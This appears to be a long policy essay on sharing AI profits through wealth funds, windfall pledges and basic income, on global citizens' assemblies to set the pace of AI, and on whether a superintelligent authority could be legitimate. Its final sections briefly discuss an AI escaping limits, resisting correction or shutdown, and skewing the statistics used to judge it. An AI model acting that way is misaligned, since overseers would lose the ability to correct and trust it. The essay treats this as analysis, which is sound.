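Tying people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry could be useful, although Futurism criticizes OpenAI's proposal for doing so. If AI replaces a great many workers, its owners will probably be earning a lot, so the fund would pay most when people needed it most. If AI disappoints, the payments would shrink but more people would keep their wages. The bad case is that AI replaces workers while competition keeps its makers' profits low. Owning a wide range of companies would help then, since firms that use cheap AI might do well even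 if its makers did not.

### Half the shares

Senator Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much of the companies as Altman wants it to. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would come to more than $1,000 a person, although the government could spend some of the money on health care, education and housing instead.

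The office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would lose nothing it had paid for, but the payout is a percentage of the fund's value, so if AI shares fell by half, the payments would too.

Under the bill, a commission of seven people would also use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a representative of workers, one to an expert in AI safety and one to a representative of privacy interests. Half of a company's votes would be enough to block a decision that needed a majority, but not to force one through. The danger is that a president who found a way to dismiss or pressure the commissioners would have a veto over every large AI company in the country.

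Paying people could also conflict with keeping control of the companies. Technology companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. If the AI companies paid none, the fund would have to sell 5% of its remaining shares each year to make its payments, and the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 24% after 14 years. The commission could keep its voting power by paying out less, but it would then have to explain to voters why they were receiving less than $1,000.

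Companies would almost certainly challenge the tax in court as a seizure of their owners' property. Like Sanders's ban on superintelligence, the bill has little chance of passing before it lapses with the present Congress in January 2027. Public ownership has some support on the right, however. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

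### The Windfall Clause

A company is more likely to give away a fortune it doesn't have yet. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become larger than any company has earned before. The amount would depend on a company's yearly profit before tax, measured as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues, who were then at Oxford, give this schedule as an illustration:

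| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax, so a company that earns more always keeps more. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when one forecast puts world output at $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. It would owe:

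- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion

The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think the money should probably go to people worldwide, which would give the payroll clerk in Nairobi a claim that an American fund would not. If 10 billion people shared it equally, she would receive about $49. If it went only to the poorest billion, each would receive $488.

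O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band so that companies would start paying small sums long before a windfall. These payments would test the system while little was at stake, and would make it hard for a company to claim later that its promise had never been serious. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% band, and they found no company that had ever reached the 20% band.

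The schedule's main weakness is that it applies to each company separately. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and AI companies earn 9% of it, or $10.8 trillion. A single company earning all of that would owe about $1.9 trillion. Ten companies splitting it equally would each stay below the 1% threshold and owe only $96 billion in total, though people who had lost their jobs would need just as much help in either case.

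Directors of an American company have a duty to act in its interests, so O'Keefe and colleagues had to show that directors could legally sign the Windfall Clause. They argue that the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely, and that it earns goodwill from employees, customers and governments. If the chance of having to pay $488 billion is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $488 million. At one in ten, it is nearly $49 billion, and directors would find signing much harder to justify. Companies were probably easiest to persuade in 2020, when a windfall seemed less likely.

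No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, did something similar by capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

Anthropic has since made the nearest thing to a windfall pledge. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. This combines two variations that O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested, tying the pledge to a company's market value and paying it in shares. Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so 5% is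 worth $75 billion. If that value were the baseline and each rise counted from the last, then after two rises the fund could hold 9% of a company worth $3.4 trillion, or about $300 billion.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce most of its pledge, whereas under the Windfall Clause a separate organisation would receive the money and could sue if the company didn't pay. Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the extra shares are at the board's discretion. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that when Anthropic announced the pledge in October, it had not yet disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund. Experts interviewed for La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company had left itself wide leeway to judge whether it was benefiting society.

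### A basic income funded by AI

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to calculate how good AI must become before its profits could pay for one without new taxes or new jobs. In the model in Nayebi (2025), *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, machines do a fixed share of all tasks and people do the rest. The government takes part of the income that the machines earn, by taxing it or by owning some of them. The budget balances when:

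Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B ÷ Y

Here R is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of the machines, and it rises as AI improves:

R = (γ × α)^(1−ρ) × (A × κ)^ρ

Putting the second formula into the first gives γ*, the lowest AI capability that would pay for the basic income:

γ* = [ (B ÷ Y) ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × (A × κ)^ρ) ]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | productivity of AI on automated tasks, where machines before AI = 1 | to be found |
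| B ÷ Y | cost of the basic income (B) as a share of GDP (Y) | 0.11, enough for $12,000 a year per American adult |
| Θ | share of the machines' income that the public receives | 0.145, roughly what American companies pay in federal tax |
| c | part of the public's share that goes on running costs | 0.6 |
| α | share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| A | general productivity, where 2017 = 1 | 1.07 |
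| κ | value of all capital ÷ yearly output | about 3.3 |
| σ | how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1) ÷ σ | −0.52 |

With these values, γ* is about 5.6, and Nayebi concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level by about 2028 if its capability doubled every year from 2025, or by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

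The budget condition rules this out. With Θ at 0.145 and c at 0.6, the public keeps 5.8% of the machines' income. For 5.8% of R to equal 11% of GDP, R would have to be 190% of GDP. The owners can't earn almost twice as much as the whole economy produces, however much AI improves.

Another of Nayebi's cases is more believable. If the public received a third of the machines' income and running costs took half of that, R would have to be about two-thirds of GDP, and AI would need to be about three times as productive as earlier machines. So the model supports a basic income of $1,000 a month only if the government more than doubles its share of the profits, which would require a new tax or a large public stake.

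Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund when fewer companies control AI, because companies with few competitors earn more economic rent. In the model, m equal companies earn rent worth 1 ÷ (m × ε) of GDP, where ε measures how sharply customers cut back when prices rise. When total rent is larger, the government's share brings in more money, so AI does not have to be as capable to fund the income. Most of the change occurs between one company and about four, and adding companies beyond ten has little effect. Nayebi sets ε at 1, which would make a monopolist's rent equal to all of GDP, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

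But the profits come from customers. Suppose an AI monopoly raises costs by $1,000 a year for the average household, $400 for a poor one and $3,000 for a rich one. If the government took all the extra profit and shared it equally, every household would receive $1,000. Compared with having no monopoly, the poor household would be $600 better off and the rich one $2,000 worse off. If the government took only 14.5%, every household would receive $145, and the poor one would be $255 worse off. Competition would have saved the poor household the whole $400 without a tax.

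A government that paid everyone an income out of one company's profits would have a strong reason to protect that company from competitors, and perhaps from safety inspectors.

### Income or ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI ask how much control people would have over the capital that earns the money these plans give them. Of the government plans, a basic income gives people the least control, because they can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a public wealth fund, the government also has a vote as a shareholder. "Universal basic capital" goes further by giving each person their own shares.

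Philanthropy may soon distribute a great deal of money, but it gives recipients no control. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts permanently.

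Alaska shows the risk of depending on the state for income. Since 1976 it has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend. The summary of Sanders's bill cites the fund as a model, noting its $89 billion in assets and its $1,000 dividend in 2025. Paying out 4% of the fund would have given each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people about $4,800, but the legislature spent most of that money on public services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans got services such as schools and roads in return, and most have other income, but anyone living on the dividend would have been in serious trouble.

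Politicians would find it harder to take away shares that people owned themselves, but people might sell them. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's native peoples partly by giving them shares in new companies that would own land, and it banned them from selling the shares for 20 years. It later extended the ban until a company's shareholders vote to end it. The shares have mostly stayed within the community, though some of the companies earn far more than others.

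The Trump Account, created by a 2025 tax law, is the closest thing to universal basic capital that the United States has enacted. The government puts $1,000 into an account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child can't withdraw it until the year they turn 18. At 7% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents added the full amount every year would have about $173,000. The accounts would give many more people some capital but widen the gap between rich and poor children.

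The Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Musk responded to Anthropic's pledge by recommending that the company give the shares directly to the public. He also promised every child in America one SpaceX share, then worth about $146.

Owning shares does not always bring much control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company listed on the stock market, and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Even if every American received Anthropic shares and voted the same way, the seven founders could outvote them on general matters. Americans could use a cash income to buy shares with better voting rights, but Trammell and Ho give reasons why the government might provide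 the shares instead. Many people would save too little, and the others would suffer if a few owners became powerful enough to dominate politics. A single large fund could also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals and use their votes together.

### When nobody needs the workers

Trammell and Ho also describe a deeper worry, that democracy might not last once machines do all the work. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities, which made it easier for them to strike for political rights.

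Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't want, above all the elderly. That is encouraging, but pensioners are unusually well placed to keep this support. They vote in large numbers, they paid for earlier pensioners while they worked, and nearly everyone hopes to become one. Their pensions also come from governments that still need other people to work. Nobody has tested whether the support would last if almost everyone needed it and a few owners paid for it.

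The most drastic remedy Trammell and Ho consider is to give each citizen a share of the machines and a switch that turns some of them off. Citizens could use their switches together, much like a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this would be enormously risky for essential equipment, since a hacker who stole enough switches could cut off a city's electricity. They offer the idea mainly to show how far citizens' control could go. A safer version might let a large group of citizens suspend dividends to the other owners. This would hurt those owners financially without endangering anyone, but it would work only as long as the courts enforced it.

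### Companies that move abroad

Ownership has a clearer advantage over taxation when a company can move its profits abroad. Suppose an American AI company earns $100 billion a year and pays 14.5% of it in tax, or $14.5 billion. If it moved 80% of its profits to a country with no corporate tax, the United States would collect only $2.9 billion for a basic income. A public fund with 5% of the shares would still own $5 billion of the profits, and one with 50% would own $50 billion.

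Sanders's bill has rules to stop companies from avoiding the share tax by moving their headquarters abroad. The rules would apply if a company's managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. A founder who expected to reach $200 million in sales might still avoid the tax by starting the company in another country, and the public would then own none of it.

Trammell and Ho note that people who hold shares personally could collect their dividends wherever a company moved, without their own government's help. But the new country would have to let foreigners keep their shares and leave the dividends mostly untaxed.

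## Public consent: a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Shares and dividends would give people some of the income from AI, but no say in whether companies build superintelligence or how quickly. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want ordinary people to help set the pace. On 23 September 2026, they proposed a global citizens' assembly in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). Citizens' assemblies are groups of people, usually drawn by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This one would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

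### Why a slowdown needs a witness

Eleven days before the essay appeared, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Landemore and Tang argue that their agreement is not enough to stop the race. American companies say they cannot slow down because China would win, and Washington and Beijing each fear that the other would exploit any restraint.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem named after a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for a hare only when he stops trusting the others. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of five companies, that racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and that slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company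 should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all four rivals will too. It must be about 80% sure of each one, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need reassurance more than coercion. Reassuring them would require a way to check who is slowing down and a witness that every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. An assembly could set those thresholds instead, while the evaluators did the technical checking.

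The argument depends on everyone preferring the stag. If a government thought racing while its rivals slowed down was worth 15, it would race even if it fully trusted them. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will also see little value in a shared slowdown. President Trump called the companies' warnings exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). An assembly might change some minds about the danger, but reassurance about rivals wouldn't stop a government that wanted to win from racing.

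### How an assembly could work

The idea is older than the present alarm. Landemore (2023) had already called for a global assembly, with Tang and Andrew Sorota, in *Fortune*. The fullest account of how to organise one is Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from August 2026. It has three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
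2. People from many countries would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators.
3. Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would then approve, amend or replace the draft.

A lottery could give countries seats in proportion to their population. Of 1,000 members, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China, 42 from the United States and 7 from Kenya. Chance can distort a smaller group. A random group of 100 would have about an even chance of including no Kenyans. If 55% of humanity would favour a slowdown after hearing the evidence, 100 random members would fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time. With 1,000 members, this would happen in less than one in a thousand assemblies.

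But people can refuse an invitation. If half the population worries about AI and worried people are twice as likely to accept, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried, even if the lottery was fair. Organisers can correct for this if they ask about attitudes before the final draw, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020.

The global constitution would not bind governments as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite against those who violate it. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. However, the countries that control the chips, including the United States, would have to impose that penalty. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law took effect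 only in 1976.

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposes an assembly with more power. It would have 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three AI constitutions from a pool written by AI companies and others, and the government would tie federal contracts to their choice. This would give companies a financial reason to comply, but nobody outside the United States would have a vote.

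### What earlier assemblies achieved

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, a group that promotes them. In the best-known success, 99 Irish citizens and a judge spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering their country's constitutional ban on abortion. Of those who voted, 87% opposed keeping the ban as it was, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee took up the advice, 66.4% of voters repealed the ban in May 2018, and a new law took effect in January 2019. The assembly persuaded politicians to act on an issue they had avoided for decades, but the referendum gave the decision its authority.

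Taiwan has used the method on AI. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used deepfakes. Tang recounts that it then chose 447 people to reflect the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, and an AI system summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. A proposal went forward only if everyone in a group could accept it. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed to the final package, parties across the legislature supported it, and adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang was the minister responsible, and new legal duties on platforms probably explain more of the fall than the discussions do.

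A government can ask a citizens' assembly for advice and then adopt only some of it, as France did. Its Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In 2021 the members gave the government's handling of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, claims that the government implemented more than 60% of the proposals. That figure is hard to reconcile with the members' low rating unless it includes the weakened proposals.

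The closest precedent for Landemore and Tang's assembly is the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis. Organisers chose 100 places at random, favouring more populated areas, and asked community groups to find candidates near each one. A second lottery chose one person per place. The 100 members, many of whom needed interpreters, met online for 68 hours over about 11 weeks and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with different jobs on different continents can deliberate together. But the governments in Glasgow had never agreed to respond, and the declaration had no visible effect on what they signed.

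### OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs"

AI companies have consulted the public too. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders called for people to decide democratically on the limits for AI, and the company offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how to do this. Nearly 1,000 teams applied to the programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. The winners tried methods such as online discussions led by AI and collecting people's judgements on difficult cases. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. It later set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules.

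Landemore, who advised the programme, says that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She has similar complaints about OpenAI's rivals. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans, which was less biased than the standard one in some areas. But a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, but has not made them permanent. In each case the company chose the question and did not have to act on the answer.

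### What counts as strong public support?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would give the public a veto. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and more than 50,000 people signed soon after the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety. The halt MIRI proposes could end once superintelligence was safe, but the Statement would let the public refuse it even then. The Statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or which public must give it.

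The institute released its own poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described superhuman AI to them, including its possible benefits and risks, then classed 64% as not "bought in", 16% as bought in and 16% as ambiguous. But according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. If scientists did agree that it was safe, and people kept to their answers, support would rise to between 50% and 66%, though nobody has set a threshold for strong support.

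Poll results can depend as much on the choices offered as on people's opinions. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Much like the Statement's ban, the one in the poll would last until research proved more powerful systems safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
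| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters prefer a ban by 63% to 17% in one comparison and reject one by 66% to 21% in another, so a campaigner could truthfully report majority support for a ban and a company could truthfully report majority opposition. The most reasonable reading is that voters want enforced rules, and would choose a ban if they could not have those rules.

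Questions about pace are simpler but less useful to a government deciding what to do. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The answers don't show how much slower people want AI to advance, or how many years of delay to a cancer drug they would accept in return.

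Wording also affects polls about catastrophe. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should act on it. But in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that only 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. These answers are compatible, since people can worry about an unlikely disaster, but politicians could use them to justify different policies.

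Many people also answer these questions without knowing much about the subject. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March "how much do you feel you know about AI", 53% said "just some" or "hardly anything". A patient can't give informed consent to an operation that nobody has explained, and a quick answer to a pollster seems a similarly weak basis for consent to superintelligence.

A better measure would combine a poll with an assembly. In deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers poll a random sample, let the members read balanced material and question experts, and then poll them again. Pollsters could do this around the world and ask directly whether people would accept superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe. A single global threshold would not be enough, because support could reach two-thirds of humanity even if everyone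 in Africa said no, as long as 83% of people elsewhere said yes. The rule could therefore require a majority in every region as well. It could also require a new poll every year or two, so that people could change their minds before it was too late.

### Who chooses the experts

In *Public Participation in AI Governance With Hélène Landemore*, a podcast from the law site Lawfare, Landemore (2026) argues against leaving AI's purpose and limits solely to politicians, technical experts and companies. How much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress is a question of values, and a computer scientist has no special authority to answer it. Her case rests on decisions of this kind. Members of an assembly could not work out why a model had escaped from a test, and they could not meet quickly enough to handle an emergency.

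The answer also depends on facts that experts dispute. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points. Members would probably vote against the delay if the organisers invited an expert who expected a cut of 0.1 points, and for it if the expert expected 2 points. The organisers could therefore influence the result by their choice of expert, without misleading anyone. Letting members call their own witnesses and publishing all the evidence would help.

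The companies would have even more influence over Landemore's first stage, because it would run on their chatbots. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A model's summary of the world's opinions might therefore be skewed towards the values in its own answers. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she admits that a few companies would still control them all. Her main safeguard is that people would review the draft in the later stages, with the UN guaranteeing that the companies did not own the result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to join too. Even then, people there might not feel free to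 criticise their government's policy.

Other critics object to the lottery itself. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's wider theory in The Nation, argues that replacing elections with lotteries would make the system undemocratic. Each of the world's nearly six billion adults would have about a one in six million chance of a seat in an assembly of 1,000, and the rest could not vote the members out. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour than to temporary groups. Unions, parties and churches can keep up pressure for years after an assembly disbands. The objection about replacing elections is weaker against an assembly that only advises elected governments, and Landemore would combine hers with referendums where possible.

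### Too slow for the people alive, too early for the rest

Ireland needed more than two years to get from the first meeting of its assembly to a new law. Landemore replies that the chatbot consultation would be ready within months, and that the slower stages could correct it if there was time. She defends starting with an unrepresentative group by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. But those generations were still there to amend their constitutions. If the first draft allowed a system that nobody could control, there might be no later stage in which to correct it, so a cautious first draft would be easier to correct than a permissive one.

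A single decision about the pace of AI would also not be enough, because companies release new models every few weeks. An assembly could instead set general rules in advance, such as how strong the evidence of safety must be before a company can train a more capable model, and leave evaluators to apply them. It could then meet each year to revise the rules.

A lottery cannot select people who have not been born, although they have the most to lose from extinction. Living people, especially the old or sick, have a selfish reason to hurry, since faster medical progress might save them. But older people seem to be more cautious. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of American voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Self-interest may therefore be a smaller problem than it looks, though concern about AI can also be about scams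 or jobs.

Assemblies can at least ask their members to consider the future. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, officials asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and those residents were more willing than others to make sacrifices now for later generations. Some assemblies on AI could reserve seats for members with that role. These members would still have to guess what people in 2060 would want, including whether they would rather have had superintelligence sooner.

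## Human autonomy: could people rightly accept a superintelligent authority?

A citizens' assembly leaves decisions to people, even if they decide badly. The alternative is to hand them over to AI systems that decide better. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, rejected this in a November 2026 essay, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to VOA. But he also found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were.

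People could be tempted to accept a superintelligent authority. In the AI 2040 scenario, the American and Chinese presidents end up shouting at each other over whether to allow a new AI method. A superintelligence with a better understanding of the method than either president could settle their dispute in seconds. If both countries agreed to obey its rulings on AI safety alone, and it ruled well, it is not obvious what anyone could reasonably object to.

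### Six conditions for acceptable authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, draws on political theory and AI safety research to set six conditions that an artificial authority would have to meet. Rost first applies each condition to something that already exists.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing case |
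|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the justification for the authority's power. Being better at the job is not enough. | Software that helps judges pass sentence |
| Accountability | The authority shows its reasoning, answers questions and faces consequences. | Central banks |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down. | Roman dictators |
| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so they do not depend on its goodwill. | The European Commission |
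| Subsidiarity | It handles only problems that lower levels of government cannot. | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws |
| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails. | Financial regulation after 2008 |

Rost holds that an authority must meet all six conditions to be acceptable, but he concedes that existing expert institutions do not meet all of them perfectly. His argument must therefore show that a superintelligence would fail in some way that central banks and courts do not, or it would rule them out too.

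Central banks are a good comparison because they are unelected and few voters can follow their reasoning. Governments let them set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy even when this causes inflation later. Rost finds that central banks are largely accountable. They publish minutes, their governors answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. Legislators don't need to understand the bank's economic models to see that something went wrong if the inflation target is 2% and prices rise by 9%, and their own economists can judge the bank's explanation.

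These checks can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose published minutes, questioning and the appointment of governors would each miss a serious mistake 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the same economists, and fail only when those economists cannot follow what the bank did, all three miss it 20% of the time.

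Courts have already dealt with reasoning they could not inspect. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost sees this as a partial failure of legitimacy. Still, people could have understood the formula if they had seen it, and a judge who distrusted a score could ignore it. Researchers could also test the program from outside, and found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers given a little information about each defendant.

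### Where a superintelligence falls short

Rost then imagines a superintelligent authority with very modest powers. A constitution would limit it to one field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National governments would keep all their other powers. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the authority, and its mandate would continue only if they renewed it periodically. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job, because no constitution would help much otherwise.

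He argues that this authority would still fail four of the six conditions because of the gap in ability itself.

On the philosopher John Rawls's view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Legitimacy fails here because people cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot follow. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if every step were shown. A superintelligence's reasoning may be of the second kind, unlike a judge's 200-page opinion, which a patient reader can follow.

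The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kind master never gives a harsh order is still unfree, because the master could always change his mind. People can limit an official's power by rewriting the rules of the office, but a superintelligence's power would come from being so much more capable than everyone else, which new rules would not change.

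Subsidiarity fails because the authority's remit would keep growing. Legislatures that saw it do well would vote to give it more work. In a crisis it might go beyond its mandate, and people would forgive it if the result was good. Problems also overlap, so a system that enforced an AI treaty might have good reasons to get involved in electricity or trade. Limits of this kind are weak even between human institutions. In 2012, 12 national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, but the rules only required the Commission to reconsider. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because governments didn't support it.

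Resilience fails because everything would depend on one system. Rost thinks better design might solve this problem and the problem of growing powers. For example, several superintelligences could check one another, and an independent court could enforce the limits. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination, however, need new political theory.

He is more hopeful about accountability and corrigibility, since both depend partly on technical progress. But the checks that keep an authority accountable would no longer be independent, because the people reading the minutes, asking the questions and imposing the consequences would all be unable to follow its reasoning. Corrigibility is paradoxical, because the system would have to accept limits that it was able to escape. It might accept them willingly, but that would require someone to have already solved the problem of giving it the right goals.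 Engineers might instead make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable.

An obvious objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail Rost's conditions, because he took them from democratic theory and applied them to a ruler he had defined as beyond human understanding. He answers that the conditions give varied results for existing institutions, which wouldn't happen if he had rigged them. This shows that the conditions are useful for judging human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could meet them.

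Rost may also be too quick to assume that a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to give reasons that people could follow. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 1,022,117 takes a long time by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that they are 1,009 and 1,013. A superintelligence could earn a kind of legitimacy in fields like this, where it would have to convince people each time. But many political decisions can't be checked this way. If it told governments to close their borders because of a new virus, no quick calculation would show whether the advice was right.

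The distinction between non-domination and corrigibility also looks less firm than Rost suggests. If engineers could guarantee that a system would always obey an order to shut down, people would have real power over it, however clever it was, though they would still need to know when to give the order.

### Deferring to an expert nobody can check

People already defer to experts whose decisions they cannot judge, such as pilots and surgeons. But other people can judge those decisions. Investigators study flight recorders, surgeons review deaths among one another's patients, and a patient can ask for a second opinion before agreeing to an operation. A second human opinion on a superintelligence's decision might be worth very little. Another superintelligence could give one, but then people would need a reason to trust that system too.

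People could still judge the authority by its results. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this the most promising defence but sees two difficulties with it. The authority's decisions would change the world, so it would be hard to know what would have happened without them. The authority could also influence the statistics people used to judge it.

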